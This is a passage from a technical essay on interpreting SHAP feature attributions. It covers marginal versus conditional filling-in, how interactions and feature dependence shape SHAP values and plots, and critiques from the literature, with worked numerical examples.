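Marginal filling-in has the opposite weakness. It ignores the correlation, so it runs the model on cases unlike any in the data. In the example with correlation 0.8, fewer than one in 100,000 real cases with feature 1 equal to 2 would have feature 2 below −1. When marginal filling-in replaces feature 2 in such a case, about 16% of its draws are below −1.

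The model's output for such combinations is largely an accident of training, because no data constrained it there. Suppose, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) do in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, that two features are always both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The three models below then make the same prediction for every case that can occur. For the case (1, 1), they get these SHAP values:

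| Model | Marginal SHAP values | Conditional SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| $x_2$ | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| $11x_1 - 10x_2$ | 5.5 and −5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The marginal values are correct for someone who cares about how the formulas differ, but they will seem odd to someone who only sees real cases, because formulas that behave identically on those cases get explanations that can differ without limit. Marginal values can also be abused. Hiabu and colleagues point to 2020 experiments in which Slack and colleagues exploited extrapolation to hide the importance of protected features.

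### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling-in and used marginal filling-in as an approximation, which is exact if the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with marginal filling-in. They wanted to stop others from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation.

They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers fed into the model. A patient's weight and blood pressure may influence each other or share a cause. In the computer, they are separate inputs, and one can change either without changing the other. To measure an input's effect on the output, one sets it to a value and leaves the distribution of the other inputs unchanged, which is marginal filling-in. This requires no knowledge of how patients' features are causally related, because the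 only causal claim is that the inputs determine the output.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index zero importance, while conditional SHAP gave it some, which reduced the importance given to the other features. Conditional SHAP can therefore help show whether a model relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its developers left out, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a plain correlation analysis can also find features that stand in for that attribute.

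They support marginal filling-in with an experiment on loan applicants. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and set up to ten of them to the average, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result was nearly inevitable because the model was linear in the log odds, and in a linear model a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly how much the output falls when that feature is set to its mean. The experiment does show a problem with the conditional ranking, which would lead some applicants to change features that the model barely uses.

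To illustrate the case for conditional filling-in, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by mean absolute SHAP recovered more of the 40 with conditional than with marginal filling-in, because the conditional version also gave credit to genes the lasso had dropped. But marginal SHAP did about as well when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas preparing to compute the conditional values took six hours.

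All the models in these experiments are linear and have no interactions, so the experiments cannot show how either version behaves when interactions enter the SHAP values. For a reader who wants to know what a model does with its inputs, I think Janzing and colleagues have the better argument, because a feature can have a conditional SHAP value of 0.4 either because the model uses it or merely because it correlates with a feature the model uses. For a reader who wants to know which features carry information about the outcome, the conditional version is the relevant one, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* calls extrapolation "a genuine cost".

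*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) splits a feature's effect on the prediction into a direct part and an indirect part that runs through other features, but this requires knowing the causal relations among the features. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) tested versions of SHAP with analysts, who found the variant that draws every unknown feature separately the clearest. This variant also breaks the correlations among the unknown features, which ordinary marginal filling-in preserves. It therefore produces even more unrealistic cases, so its clarity is a weak reason to use it.

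### Whether correlation makes SHAP values meaningless

Hiabu and colleagues go much further and claim that when features are correlated, a local explanation cannot be meaningful unless it specifies all interactions. They argue that other explanations mislead the reader in one of two ways. Marginal SHAP values depend on extrapolation, so they can differ between models that agree on all real data. Explanations that avoid extrapolation depend on the correlations, so they can credit a feature that has no effect.

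Both steps are correct, as the examples above confirm, but the conclusion is too broad. The features of the model $f(x) = x_1$ are strongly correlated, yet its marginal SHAP values of 1 and 0 describe it perfectly. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that marginal SHAP values do this for every model that is a sum of single-feature functions, however dependent the features are. The conclusion could be limited to models with interactions, since other models have no interactions for SHAP values to leave out. But even then, the problem can arise without correlation. In the house-price example, size and location were independent, and the SHAP value of size still mixed its main effect with half of the interaction.

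The proposed fix, listing all components, is also incomplete. It separates main effects from interactions, and it would reveal the unused feature in the conditional decomposition, where $0.8x_2$ and $-0.8x_2$ cancel for every case. But it does not address extrapolation. The models $x_1$ and $11x_1 - 10x_2$ have no interactions under marginal filling-in, so their main effects equal their SHAP values and differ just as much between the two models. A more defensible claim would be that one number per feature hides any interactions a model has, and that correlation adds a separate ambiguity that reporting the interactions does not remove.

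### Separating interactions from dependencies

With conditional filling-in, a component can mix the interaction between two features in the model with the statistical dependence between those features. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) shows how to separate the two. Its method analyses how well features predict a target across all cases, so it does not explain individual predictions.

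They define the predictive power $v(S)$ of a set of features as the variance in the target that the best possible predictor explains from those features alone. For two groups of features, $J$ and $\bar J$, the joint predictive power may be more or less than the sum of the separate ones. To find out why, they fit the best predictor of the form $g_J + g_{\bar J}$, which allows interactions within each group but not between them. Whatever the best unrestricted predictor adds to this is the pure interaction $h$. The difference then splits into

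$$v(J \cup \bar J) - v(J) - v(\bar J) = \mathrm{Var}(h) - \mathrm{Dep}(J, \bar J),$$

$$\mathrm{Dep}(J, \bar J) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[g_J \mid X_{\bar J}]\big) + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[g_{\bar J} \mid X_J]\big) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g_J, g_{\bar J}).$$

The first term, $\mathrm{Var}(h)$, is the variance that only an interaction can explain, and it is never negative. $\mathrm{Dep}$ is zero if the groups are independent. Its two variances measure how well each group can replace the other, and its covariance measures whether their effects tend to push in the same direction.

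In one of their examples, students earn four exam points for doing the homework and another four for studying at least ten hours, with no interaction. Students who do one tend to do the other. Each feature alone explains a variance of 9, but together they explain only 12, which is 6 less than the sum of the separate figures. This shortfall comes entirely from the dependence between the features. If the points also include a pure interaction, the joint figure rises to 15 and the separate ones stay at 9.

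Interaction and dependence between features can also cancel each other out. König and colleagues construct a target from two correlated features and their product. Each feature alone explains half of the variance, and both together explain all of it. Two independent features with purely additive effects can give the same figures. In the correlated case, the interaction adds 26% of the variance and the dependence takes away 26%, so no summary of predictive power reveals either one.

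They find both forces in data on 20,433 Californian housing districts. Removing longitude or latitude reduces the model's predictive power the most, but mainly because the two interact: together they identify a location. Closeness to the ocean predicts prices well on its own, but it looks unimportant by the same measure because the coordinates can replace it.

For $f(x) = x_1$ with a correlation of 0.8, the best additive fit is the model itself, so the pure interaction is zero. König and colleagues would therefore attribute the −0.8 from the conditional decomposition to dependence between the features. With two features, their definition agrees with the decomposition that Ferrere and colleagues study. Interactions under this definition still depend on how the features are distributed, as well as on the model, because the best additive fit does.

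### What to report about the choice

Sarpong and Commey say the value function is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation, and they want authors to publish such assumptions with their results. For SHAP, that means reporting the method for replacing unknown features and the background data, including how many cases it contains and how the authors chose them. A baseline explanation should also include the reference values, and a conditional one the method for estimating the conditional distributions, since different methods can give different numbers. For TreeSHAP, authors should also report the software version and the setting, because the default has changed.

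Readers also need to know which features are strongly correlated. A note such as "Interventional SHAP; unknown features drawn jointly from 500 random training cases; age and blood pressure correlate at 0.6" might be enough. If resources allow, authors can compute marginal and conditional values for the same case. A large gap between them suggests that dependence between features affects the explanation, but a small gap doesn't rule this out. In the model with the product term, both versions give each feature 1.25, even though the interaction is 1.5 in one and −0.5 in the other.

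## Reading the SHAP values of one prediction

Given the background data and a way of filling in unknown features, a SHAP value is exactly the feature's average contribution over all orders of revealing the features. From the SHAP values of one prediction, a reader can't tell whether a feature with a value of zero has no effect, whether increasing a feature with a positive value would raise the prediction, or whether two features with equal values affect the prediction in the same way. Readers tend to assume all three, but each holds only for some models.

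### A zero with two effects behind it

Hiabu and colleagues construct a misleading zero from the function

$$m(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2,$$

where both features have mean zero and variance one, and their correlation is 0.3. Take a case with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -0.7$. The output is −1.1, and the average output is 0.6.

| Component | Formula | Value | Credit to feature 1 | Credit to feature 2 |
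|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $2 \cdot 0.3$ | 0.6 | | |
| Main effect of feature 1 | $x_1 - 0.6$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | |
| Main effect of feature 2 | $x_2 - 0.6$ | −1.3 | | −1.3 |
| Interaction | $2x_1x_2 + 0.6$ | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| **SHAP value** | | | **0** | **−1.7** |

Feature 1 has a main effect of 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4, so its SHAP value is zero. But with $x_2$ held at −0.7, the function is $-0.7 - 0.4x_1$, so each unit increase in $x_1$ lowers the output by 0.4.

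Feature 1's SHAP value is 0 because it is the mean of two opposite effects, one for each order in which the features can be revealed. If feature 1 comes first, the expected output rises from 0.6 to 1, a standalone effect of +0.4. If feature 2 comes first, revealing feature 1 then lowers the expected output from −0.7 to −1.1, an in-context effect of −0.4.

The standalone effect is the same as the main effect. The in-context effect is the main effect plus the whole interaction, here 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The SHAP value is the main effect plus half of the interaction, so it is midway between the standalone and in-context effects. This also holds with more features, as long as the model has no interactions of three or more features. The in-context effect then includes all of a feature's pair interactions in full, and the SHAP value includes half of each.

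The cancellation also occurs without the correlation. Suppose the two features are independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the function is unchanged. The average output is now 0, the main effects are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the interaction is $2x_1x_2$.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
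| 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, $x_2$ is −1, and $x_1$ has a SHAP value of 0 whichever value it takes. Yet switching $x_1$ from −1 to 1 lowers the output from 0 to −2. The explanation assigns this drop to $x_2$ instead, whose SHAP value falls from 0 to −2 although $x_2$ has not changed.

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) uses what is in effect the same function, with the signs reversed, as a model of university admissions. The score is $g + d - 2gd$, where $g$ is 1 for women and −1 for men, and $d$ is 1 for department 1 and −1 for the other department. Applicants with a positive score get in. A woman who applies to department 1 scores 0. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average score is also 0, and so are both her SHAP values. A man who applies there scores 2 and gets in. Department 1 admits only men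 and the other department admits only women, but an auditor who looked up the woman's SHAP value for gender would see no sign of this.

### What the sign refers to

A positive SHAP value means that revealing the feature's value raises the expected prediction, averaged over all orders in which the features can be revealed. It compares this case with the background data, so it doesn't show how the prediction would change if the feature increased slightly. In a linear model, for example, the SHAP value is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its mean, which is positive when both factors are negative. A person with below-average income can therefore have a positive SHAP value for income even though more income lowers the score.

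In a linear model, one can tell whether raising a feature would raise the output from the sign of its SHAP value and whether the feature is above or below its mean. This doesn't work when the effect is curved. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, which has only one feature and therefore no interactions. Here $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the average output is 0. Someone with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2, and hence a SHAP value of 2. Since 1 is above the mean, this person might conclude that raising $x$ would raise the score. But 2 is the maximum, so any change in $x$ lowers it.

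Bordt and von Luxburg make the general point that SHAP values have no connection with the gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes with each feature. SHAP values also do not approximate the model around the case, though many people believe they do. They need not depend on how the model behaves near the case at all, because the values of the unknown features come from the background data.

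Interactions can also make the sign of a SHAP value misleading. In Hiabu and colleagues' example, raising $x_1$ from 1 to 2 while leaving $x_2$ at −0.7 lowers the output from −1.1 to −1.5 but raises the SHAP value of feature 1 from 0 to 0.3. If the two features are independent and normally distributed, the SHAP value of feature 1 is $x_1(1 + x_2)$ and its in-context effect is $x_1(1 + 2x_2)$. These have opposite signs whenever $x_2$ lies between −1 and −0.5, which happens in about 15% of cases. Misleading signs are therefore more common than exact zeros, which are unusual with continuous features.

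Someone who wants to know how to get a different outcome needs a tool other than SHAP. Kumar and colleagues point to counterfactual explanations, which show how the input could be changed to get the desired output. They also point to versions that consider only features a person can change.

### Equal values and different roles

*Shapley Residuals* compares two models of three independent features with mean zero and variance one:

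$$f_1 = x_1 + x_2 + x_3, \qquad f_2 = x_1 + 2x_2x_3.$$

At (1, 1, 1), both models return 3, and all three SHAP values are 1 in each. But raising $x_2$ by one unit adds 1 to the first model's output and 2 to the second's. We can distinguish the models by their standalone and in-context effects. In the first model, both effects are 1 for every feature. In the second, both are 1 for $x_1$, but $x_2$ and $x_3$ each have a standalone effect of 0 and an in-context effect of 2. Features with nearly identical SHAP values often have different roles in real data too. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) gave different role labels to 45–57% of such feature pairs.

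Products are an extreme case. Kumar and colleagues showed in 2020 that if a model multiplies $d$ independent features with mean zero, every feature gets a SHAP value of $f(x)/d$, regardless of its own value. With two features at 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5. They regard this as a defect because one feature is so much larger than the other. But the equal split is hard to fault as a division of credit, because setting either feature to zero would make the output zero, and doubling either one would double it. The equal values are misleading only if they are read as the effect of changing each feature by the same amount. Adding 1 to the first feature raises the output to 1.1, while adding 1 to the second raises it to 11.

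Kumar and colleagues take an example about necessary and sufficient causes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A beetle species grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. People who explain why a beetle with both mutations has long wings mention the temperature, because without it the wings would be short, whereas either mutation could be missing. Kumar and colleagues argue that dividing the outcome among all three causes conflicts with this way of explaining. But SHAP also ranks temperature first. If the reference case is a beetle with neither the temperature nor the mutations, temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6. These values don't show the reason for the ranking, which is that long wings require the temperature but only one of the two mutations. The in-context effects do show it, because they are 1 for temperature and 0 for each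 mutation.

*Shapley Residuals* proposes a warning for such cases. If a feature contributes the same amount regardless of what else is known, its SHAP value is that amount, but if its contributions differ, the SHAP value may match none of them. To measure this, the method takes all the changes in expected output that feature $k$ causes and sets the changes caused by other features to zero. It then uses least squares to find the value function whose changes come closest to this pattern. This fit also gives the SHAP value of $k$, and the part of the pattern it can't reproduce is the feature's Shapley residual.

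With two features, the length of the residual is half the size of the interaction, which is the amount that SHAP mixes into each value. In Hiabu and colleagues' example it is 0.4 for both features, so feature 1 would come with the warning "0, residual 0.4". In $f_2$ above, only $x_2$ and $x_3$ have nonzero residuals. Residuals are also defined for groups of features, and the residual of $x_2$ and $x_3$ together is zero, so they interact only with each other.

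A feature's residual has no sign and doesn't show which other features are involved in an interaction, so one has to test groups of features to find them. Calculating the residual exactly requires the value function for every subset of features. When absent features are filled in from their conditional distribution, a large residual may not indicate an interaction in the model, because correlation between features produces a residual even in a linear model. For $x_1 + 3x_2$ at (1, 1), both residuals are twice the correlation.

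### What can be said for the SHAP value

The arithmetic in these examples is correct. The equal split follows from the symmetry axiom, and the values 0 and −1.7 account for the whole fall from the average of 0.6 to Hiabu and colleagues' prediction of −1.1. SHAP was designed to summarise one prediction, and its value for feature 1 is zero because it averages +0.4 and −0.4. If a model has no interactions, a feature's standalone and in-context effects are the same, and its SHAP value fully describes its contribution to the prediction.

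Including a share of the interactions can even be an advantage. In *Lecture 10*, Hiabu simulates insurance claims in which a sports car multiplies the claim rate by 1.3 for drivers under 35 and by 0.7 for those between 45 and 65. These effects nearly cancel out across all drivers, so the partial dependence plot suggests that the type of car has no effect. Hiabu then fits a boosted tree model to these data. For one young driver, the sports car has a main effect of −0.004 and an interaction with age of +0.068, on a logarithmic scale. Its SHAP value, which includes an equal share of each component, is about 0.03. This is less than half of the interaction effect but has the right sign, whereas the main effect alone would suggest that the car hardly matters.

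Kumar and colleagues (2020) question whether people want this kind of summary. They read a set of SHAP values as explaining why the model made this prediction rather than the average one, and object that the average may not be a natural comparison, or even an output that any real case could have. The rejected woman in the admissions example wants to know why she was rejected rather than admitted. Her score equals the average, so SHAP has no difference to explain. Baseline filling-in can provide a different comparison if the reference case is a man who applied to the same department. Gender then gets −2 and department gets 0, which answers her question. This works because the reference case differs from hers in only one feature. If it differed in several, each SHAP value would again be an average over orders, and the effect of changing that feature alone would be only one of the numbers in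 the average.

They also attack the additivity axiom, which lets one add up the SHAP values of several models. Without it, the other axioms would allow a rule that assigns zero to unused features and divides the total equally among the rest. This rule would be useless for a linear model, because every feature with some effect would get the same value, so additivity is needed to exclude it. But for a product of centred features, the SHAP values are the same as under this rule. Kumar and colleagues conclude that, for someone who wants to know which changes matter most, SHAP values are as uninformative about such a model as equal division is about a linear one. This holds for pure products, but most models mix main effects and interactions, and part of each SHAP value is then a main effect that does carry information about that feature alone.

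The more practical objection is that SHAP values may not help the people who read them. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP shows but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Weerts and colleagues, who found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. The defence of the equal split is sound, but few of these readers were asking the question that the split answers.

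### The criticism from logic

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, judge SHAP by a different standard, based on the smallest sets of features that guarantee a prediction. If the features in such a set keep their values, the model returns the same class whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one of these sets, and otherwise irrelevant. The paper shows that irrelevant features can get larger SHAP values than relevant ones, and concludes that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. An extensively revised version appeared in Communications of the ACM as *Explainability is Not a Game*.

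The revised article uses a decision tree that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student takes up. For honours students the prediction is always 1. For other students it is 4 if they study arts and come from a non-urban home, 7 if they study arts and come from an urban home, and 0 if they study humanities or sciences. All combinations of features are equally likely, so the average prediction is about 1.42. The prediction to be explained is for an honours student of science from an urban home. Her honours status guarantees the prediction of 1, so her subject and home are irrelevant.

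| Feature | Role by the logical standard | Standalone effect | In-context effect | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours student | Relevant | −0.42 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Urban home | Irrelevant | 0.25 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Field of study | Irrelevant | −0.92 | 0 | −0.50 |

Honours status has a SHAP value of zero because its main effect, −5/12, is cancelled by its shares of the interactions, which add up to +5/12. The other two features change nothing once her honours status is known, but SHAP also averages over orders in which they are revealed before it, and their values come from those orders. When her field is revealed first, for example, it changes the expected prediction, because learning that a student doesn't study arts rules out the predictions of 4 and 7.

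The example also depends on the two methods analysing different outputs. The SHAP values explain the number of activities, while the logical analysis concerns only whether the prediction is 1 or something else. If we code the output as 1 for "one activity" and 0 for anything else, honours status gets a SHAP value of 0.5 and the other two features get zero, in complete agreement with the logical analysis.

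This remedy isn't available for models that already return only 0 or 1, so the disagreement persists for them. Marques-Silva and Huang's first version has a tree with four yes-or-no features, where the one irrelevant feature gets the largest SHAP value, 0.17, and each relevant feature gets −0.12. Partial cancellation contributes to this order, because each relevant feature's main effect of +0.06 offsets part of its interaction shares, which total −0.18. Without that offset, the relevant features would have slightly larger values than the irrelevant one in absolute terms.

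They then checked all 65,534 functions of four yes-or-no features that do not always return the same output. In 11.9% of them, some relevant feature has a SHAP value of zero for at least one of the 16 inputs. In 61.7%, an irrelevant feature gets a larger value than a relevant one for at least one input. These problems occur in about 4% and 10% of all function-input pairs, respectively. Most of these functions also look nothing like a trained model, since the list includes every arbitrary pattern of zeros and ones.

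For such functions, a relevant feature can have a SHAP value of zero only if its contributions cancel out. If a feature is relevant, some set of other features guarantees the prediction only once this feature is added. At least one of its contributions therefore moves the expected output towards the prediction, and others must move it away for the average to be zero. The merging of main and interaction effects thus explains this half of Marques-Silva and Huang's criticism. The other half, that SHAP gives credit to irrelevant features, is a disagreement about which question to answer. The logical analysis suits someone who wants to know what guarantees the decision, but someone who wants to know what separates this case from the average has reason to count the irrelevant features too.

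### Accurate models that disagree

Because SHAP values include interactions, they depend on whether the model can represent interactions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) uses this to explain why accurate models that make the same decision often have different feature attributions. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value varies only with that feature's value. Tree models can learn interactions, and a feature's SHAP value then also varies with the values of other features.

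The ±1 example shows the mechanism without any data. The best linear approximation to $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ is $x_1 + x_2$. If a decision is "yes" whenever the output exceeds 1, both models give "yes" only for (1, 1), so they agree on every decision. But for the case (1, −1), feature 1 has a SHAP value of 1 in the linear model and 0 in the model with the interaction.

Thackshanaramana trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, then compared how SHAP ranked the features in cases that all five models put in the same class. The rank correlation, which is 1 when rankings are identical, averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression, over 93,510 comparisons in total. For defendants whom both kinds of model classified as likely to reoffend, SHAP ranked prior convictions first for a boosted tree model and age first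 for the logistic regression.

The gap is real, but the study doesn't show that interactions cause it. Trees can also represent curved main effects, which a linear model can't, and these change SHAP values too. Thackshanaramana's theorem states that the gap vanishes if the true relationship has no interactions. This is wrong because $x_1^2 + x_2$ has no interactions, yet a linear model can't represent it. Comparing trees with a generalized additive model, which allows curves but no interactions, would have separated the two causes.

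The models were not strictly equivalent either, since they agreed on the class but not necessarily on the probability. The logistic regression was somewhat less accurate, at 0.79 against about 0.82 for the trees. The study also used different SHAP algorithms for the two kinds of model. In a stricter test on identical training data, two boosted tree models with different random seeds agreed perfectly, while the correlation between trees and logistic regression was 0.369. The tree models probably agreed perfectly only because they were identical, as the software uses no randomness at its default settings. Neural networks don't fit the account well. Their average correlation with one another was 0.552, only slightly above the 0.509 between networks and trees, although all the networks can represent interactions.

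Two models that combine the features differently should get different explanations, so this kind of disagreement is not a defect of SHAP, whatever its causes. But it is a mistake to present one model's SHAP values as the reasons for a real-world outcome when the SHAP values of a similarly accurate model would rank other features highest.

### A reading procedure

For a single prediction, a few extra calculations prevent most of these misreadings.

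1. Write down the prediction and the average that SHAP compares it with. If the person who wants the explanation has another comparison in mind, such as an applicant who got in, recompute the values with that case as the reference.
2. Compute the standalone and in-context effects of every feature that the explanation will mention. Include features with a SHAP value near zero if an effect would matter, as it would for gender. With $n$ background cases, this takes about $2n$ model calls per feature, plus $n$ for the average.
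3. If the SHAP value and both effects are about the same, treat the value as the feature's own contribution. If they differ, report all three and look for the features it interacts with. Comparing only the two effects is not enough: each of the beetle's mutations has a standalone and an in-context effect of zero, but a SHAP value of 1/6. Even when all three agree, interactions of opposite sign may be cancelling.
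4. To say what a change would do, change the feature and run the model again. Don't infer the answer from the sign.
5. Name the model in the explanation, so that nobody takes its reasons for facts about the case.

An analyst could describe the result in Hiabu and colleagues' example this way: "In this model, feature 1 raises the expected output by 0.4 when feature 2 is unknown and lowers it by 0.4 when feature 2 is known, so its SHAP value is 0."

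## Reading SHAP plots and feature rankings

Analysts usually compute SHAP values for a whole dataset, then plot them against a feature's values or rank features by their mean absolute SHAP value. Interactions appear in the plot as vertical spread, but they aren't visible in the ranking, because it averages SHAP values in which main effects and interactions have already added up or cancelled out.

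### Why equal feature values get unequal SHAP values

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced the SHAP dependence plot. Each dot is one case, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and the feature's SHAP value on the vertical axis. One plot in the paper shows systolic blood pressure in a model of the risk of death, trained on health survey data from 9,932 people. People with the same blood pressure had different SHAP values for it, so the dots formed a cloud instead of a curve.

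The equal-share formula explains the cloud. Take two cases $x$ and $x'$ with the same value of feature $k$. Both have the same main effect, which drops out when we subtract one SHAP value from the other:

$$\phi_k(x) - \phi_k(x') = \sum_{S \ni k,\ |S| \ge 2} \frac{f_S(x_S) - f_S(x'_S)}{|S|}$$

In a SHAP dependence plot, vertical spread among dots at the same value of feature $k$ comes only from interactions. If feature $k$ takes part in none, all its dots lie on a single curve, its partial dependence function minus the average prediction.

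In Hiabu and colleagues' function $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, with a correlation of 0.3 between the features, the SHAP value of feature 1 is $x_1 + x_1x_2 - 0.3$. This equals $0.7 + x_2$ when $x_1 = 1$ and $1.7 + 2x_2$ when $x_1 = 2$, so the values spread twice as far at $x_1 = 2$ for the same range of $x_2$. When $x_1 = 0$, every case has a SHAP value of −0.3, even though the two features interact. In a plot of SHAP values against $x_1$, one therefore has to look at the vertical spread across the whole range of $x_1$ before ruling out an interaction.

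SHAP plots also make interactions look smaller than they are, because each feature gets only its share of the interaction. In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023), Herbinger, Wright and colleagues simulated data in which the outcome rises by 3 per unit of feature 1 when feature 3 is positive and falls by 3 per unit when it is not. In the dependence plot for feature 1, the dots form two crossing lines with slopes of about 1.5 and −1.5, so reading the effect of feature 1 off these lines gives half the true figure. For a three-way interaction it would be a third, so the plot understates an interaction more when more features are involved.

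A trend line through the cloud of dots shows the main effect if the features are independent, because the interactions then average out at each value of the feature. If the features are correlated, the line can be wrong. With the correlation of 0.3 and normally distributed features, the dots at $x_1 = 1$ centre on 1, but the main effect there is 0.4.

All this assumes marginal filling-in. With conditional filling-in, correlation between the features alone can spread the dots vertically, even in the additive model $x_1 + x_2$, because the SHAP value of feature 1 also depends on $x_2$. Lundberg and colleagues defined their SHAP values conditionally, so part of the spread in their blood pressure plot may come from dependence between the features.

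### What colouring reveals and misses

Analysts colour the dots by a second feature to find out what causes the spread. Lundberg and colleagues coloured the blood pressure plot by age and found that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people. When they removed the pairwise interactions from the SHAP values, little vertical spread remained. Most of what they removed was the interaction with age.

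It is easy to read too much into the colours of a SHAP scatter plot. The documentation page for this plot uses a model that predicts whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s, and colours each point by education. At age 20, people with more education have lower SHAP values for age than people with less. This shows only that being 20 lowers the prediction more for the well educated. The page concludes that well-educated 20-year-olds are less likely to earn that much than less educated ones, but this doesn't follow, because the vertical axis leaves out education's own SHAP value, which may more than make up the difference.

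The software can automatically choose the second feature, which sets the colour of the points. The R package shapviz uses interaction values if they are available and a heuristic if they aren't (*SHAP Dependence Plot*). The Python package has a function that estimates which features might interact. If two candidates are strongly correlated, colouring by either one will produce much the same pattern, even if the model uses only one of them.

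Two features can interact even if colouring one feature's SHAP plot by the other shows no pattern. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) gives an example with individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how the output for one case changes as one feature varies. The curves for feature 1 look disordered when coloured by feature 4, which the paper takes as a sign that the two don't interact. That is correct for its test function, where feature 4 only adds to the output. But suppose the model is $x_1x_2x_3$ and each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. At $x_1 = 1$, the SHAP values of feature 1 are 1/3 and −1/3, and each value occurs equally often with $x_2 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$. Colouring by feature 2 therefore shows no pattern, and neither does colouring by feature 3, although feature 1 interacts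 with both. The pattern appears only when the points are coloured by the product $x_2x_3$, which a reader is unlikely to try without already suspecting the interaction.

### Whether the plot makes up for a misleading value

In Hiabu and colleagues' example of a misleading zero, the case $(1, -0.7)$ has a SHAP value of zero for feature 1. They acknowledge that plotting the SHAP values of all cases would show that feature 1 matters, but argue that the plot doesn't change the value for this case. They add that SHAP values are arbitrary anyway, since two models that agree on all real data can have different SHAP values.

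Their first reply is right for someone who receives only one explanation, such as a rejected applicant. It is less convincing for an analyst who can see the plot. At $x_1 = 1$ the dots centre on 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.95 if the features are normally distributed. The dot at zero is in the lower part of a wide column, and a careful reader would ask what sets that case apart from the others.

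The second reply is more serious, because extrapolation can make the whole plot misleading. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs an example with ring-shaped data in which the function clearly depends on feature 1, but the SHAP value of feature 1 is zero for every case on the ring. It does this by choosing the function's outputs for combinations of values that never occur in the data but that marginal filling-in uses.

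The same effect can occur with only four cases. Suppose the data consist of $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ in equal numbers, and the model is $x_1 - 4x_1x_2^2$. The output equals $x_1$ in all four cases. For the first case, if feature 1 comes first, feature 2 is 0 in half of the draws and 1 or −1 in the other half. The outputs are then 1 and −3, which average −1, so the standalone effect is −1. The in-context effect is +1, because with $x_2 = 0$ known, the expected output rises from 0 to 1. The SHAP value is the average of these two effects, which is zero. It is also zero for the second case, by symmetry, and for the other two, where feature 1 has no effect in either order.

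The dependence plot for feature 1 is then a flat line at zero with no spread, even though the model's output for real cases equals feature 1. The model $x_1$ would give the same predictions for these cases, but its SHAP values would be 1, −1, 0 and 0.

Listing the components helps only partly. In the first case, the main effect of feature 1 is −1 and the interaction is +2, which shows that the model uses the feature. But the main effect has the wrong sign for anyone interested in real cases, because it includes outputs for combinations that do not occur, such as $(1, 1)$.

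Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove when a flat line can be trusted. If a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination of the features' individual values, including combinations missing from the data, the model doesn't use that feature on any of them. The second reply therefore applies to data with missing combinations, which are common when features are strongly correlated. When all combinations occur, a feature that affects the output must have a nonzero SHAP value somewhere in the plot.

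### Bicycle rentals, with SHAP values and with components

To compare SHAP plots with plots of the components, Hiabu and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict bicycle rentals from the time, season and weather. They examined the hour of the day, the temperature, and whether the day was a working day. The SHAP plots for all three features showed different values for cases with the same feature value, and hence the presence of interactions. The components showed what the interactions were:

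| Component | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Hour | Many rentals at commuting times in the morning and afternoon |
| Temperature | More rentals when it is warmer |
| Working day | No effect |
| Hour and working day | On working days, more rentals in the morning and fewer at night and around noon |
| Temperature and working day | Temperature has a slightly larger effect on days off |
| Hour and temperature | Temperature has a slightly larger effect in the afternoon |
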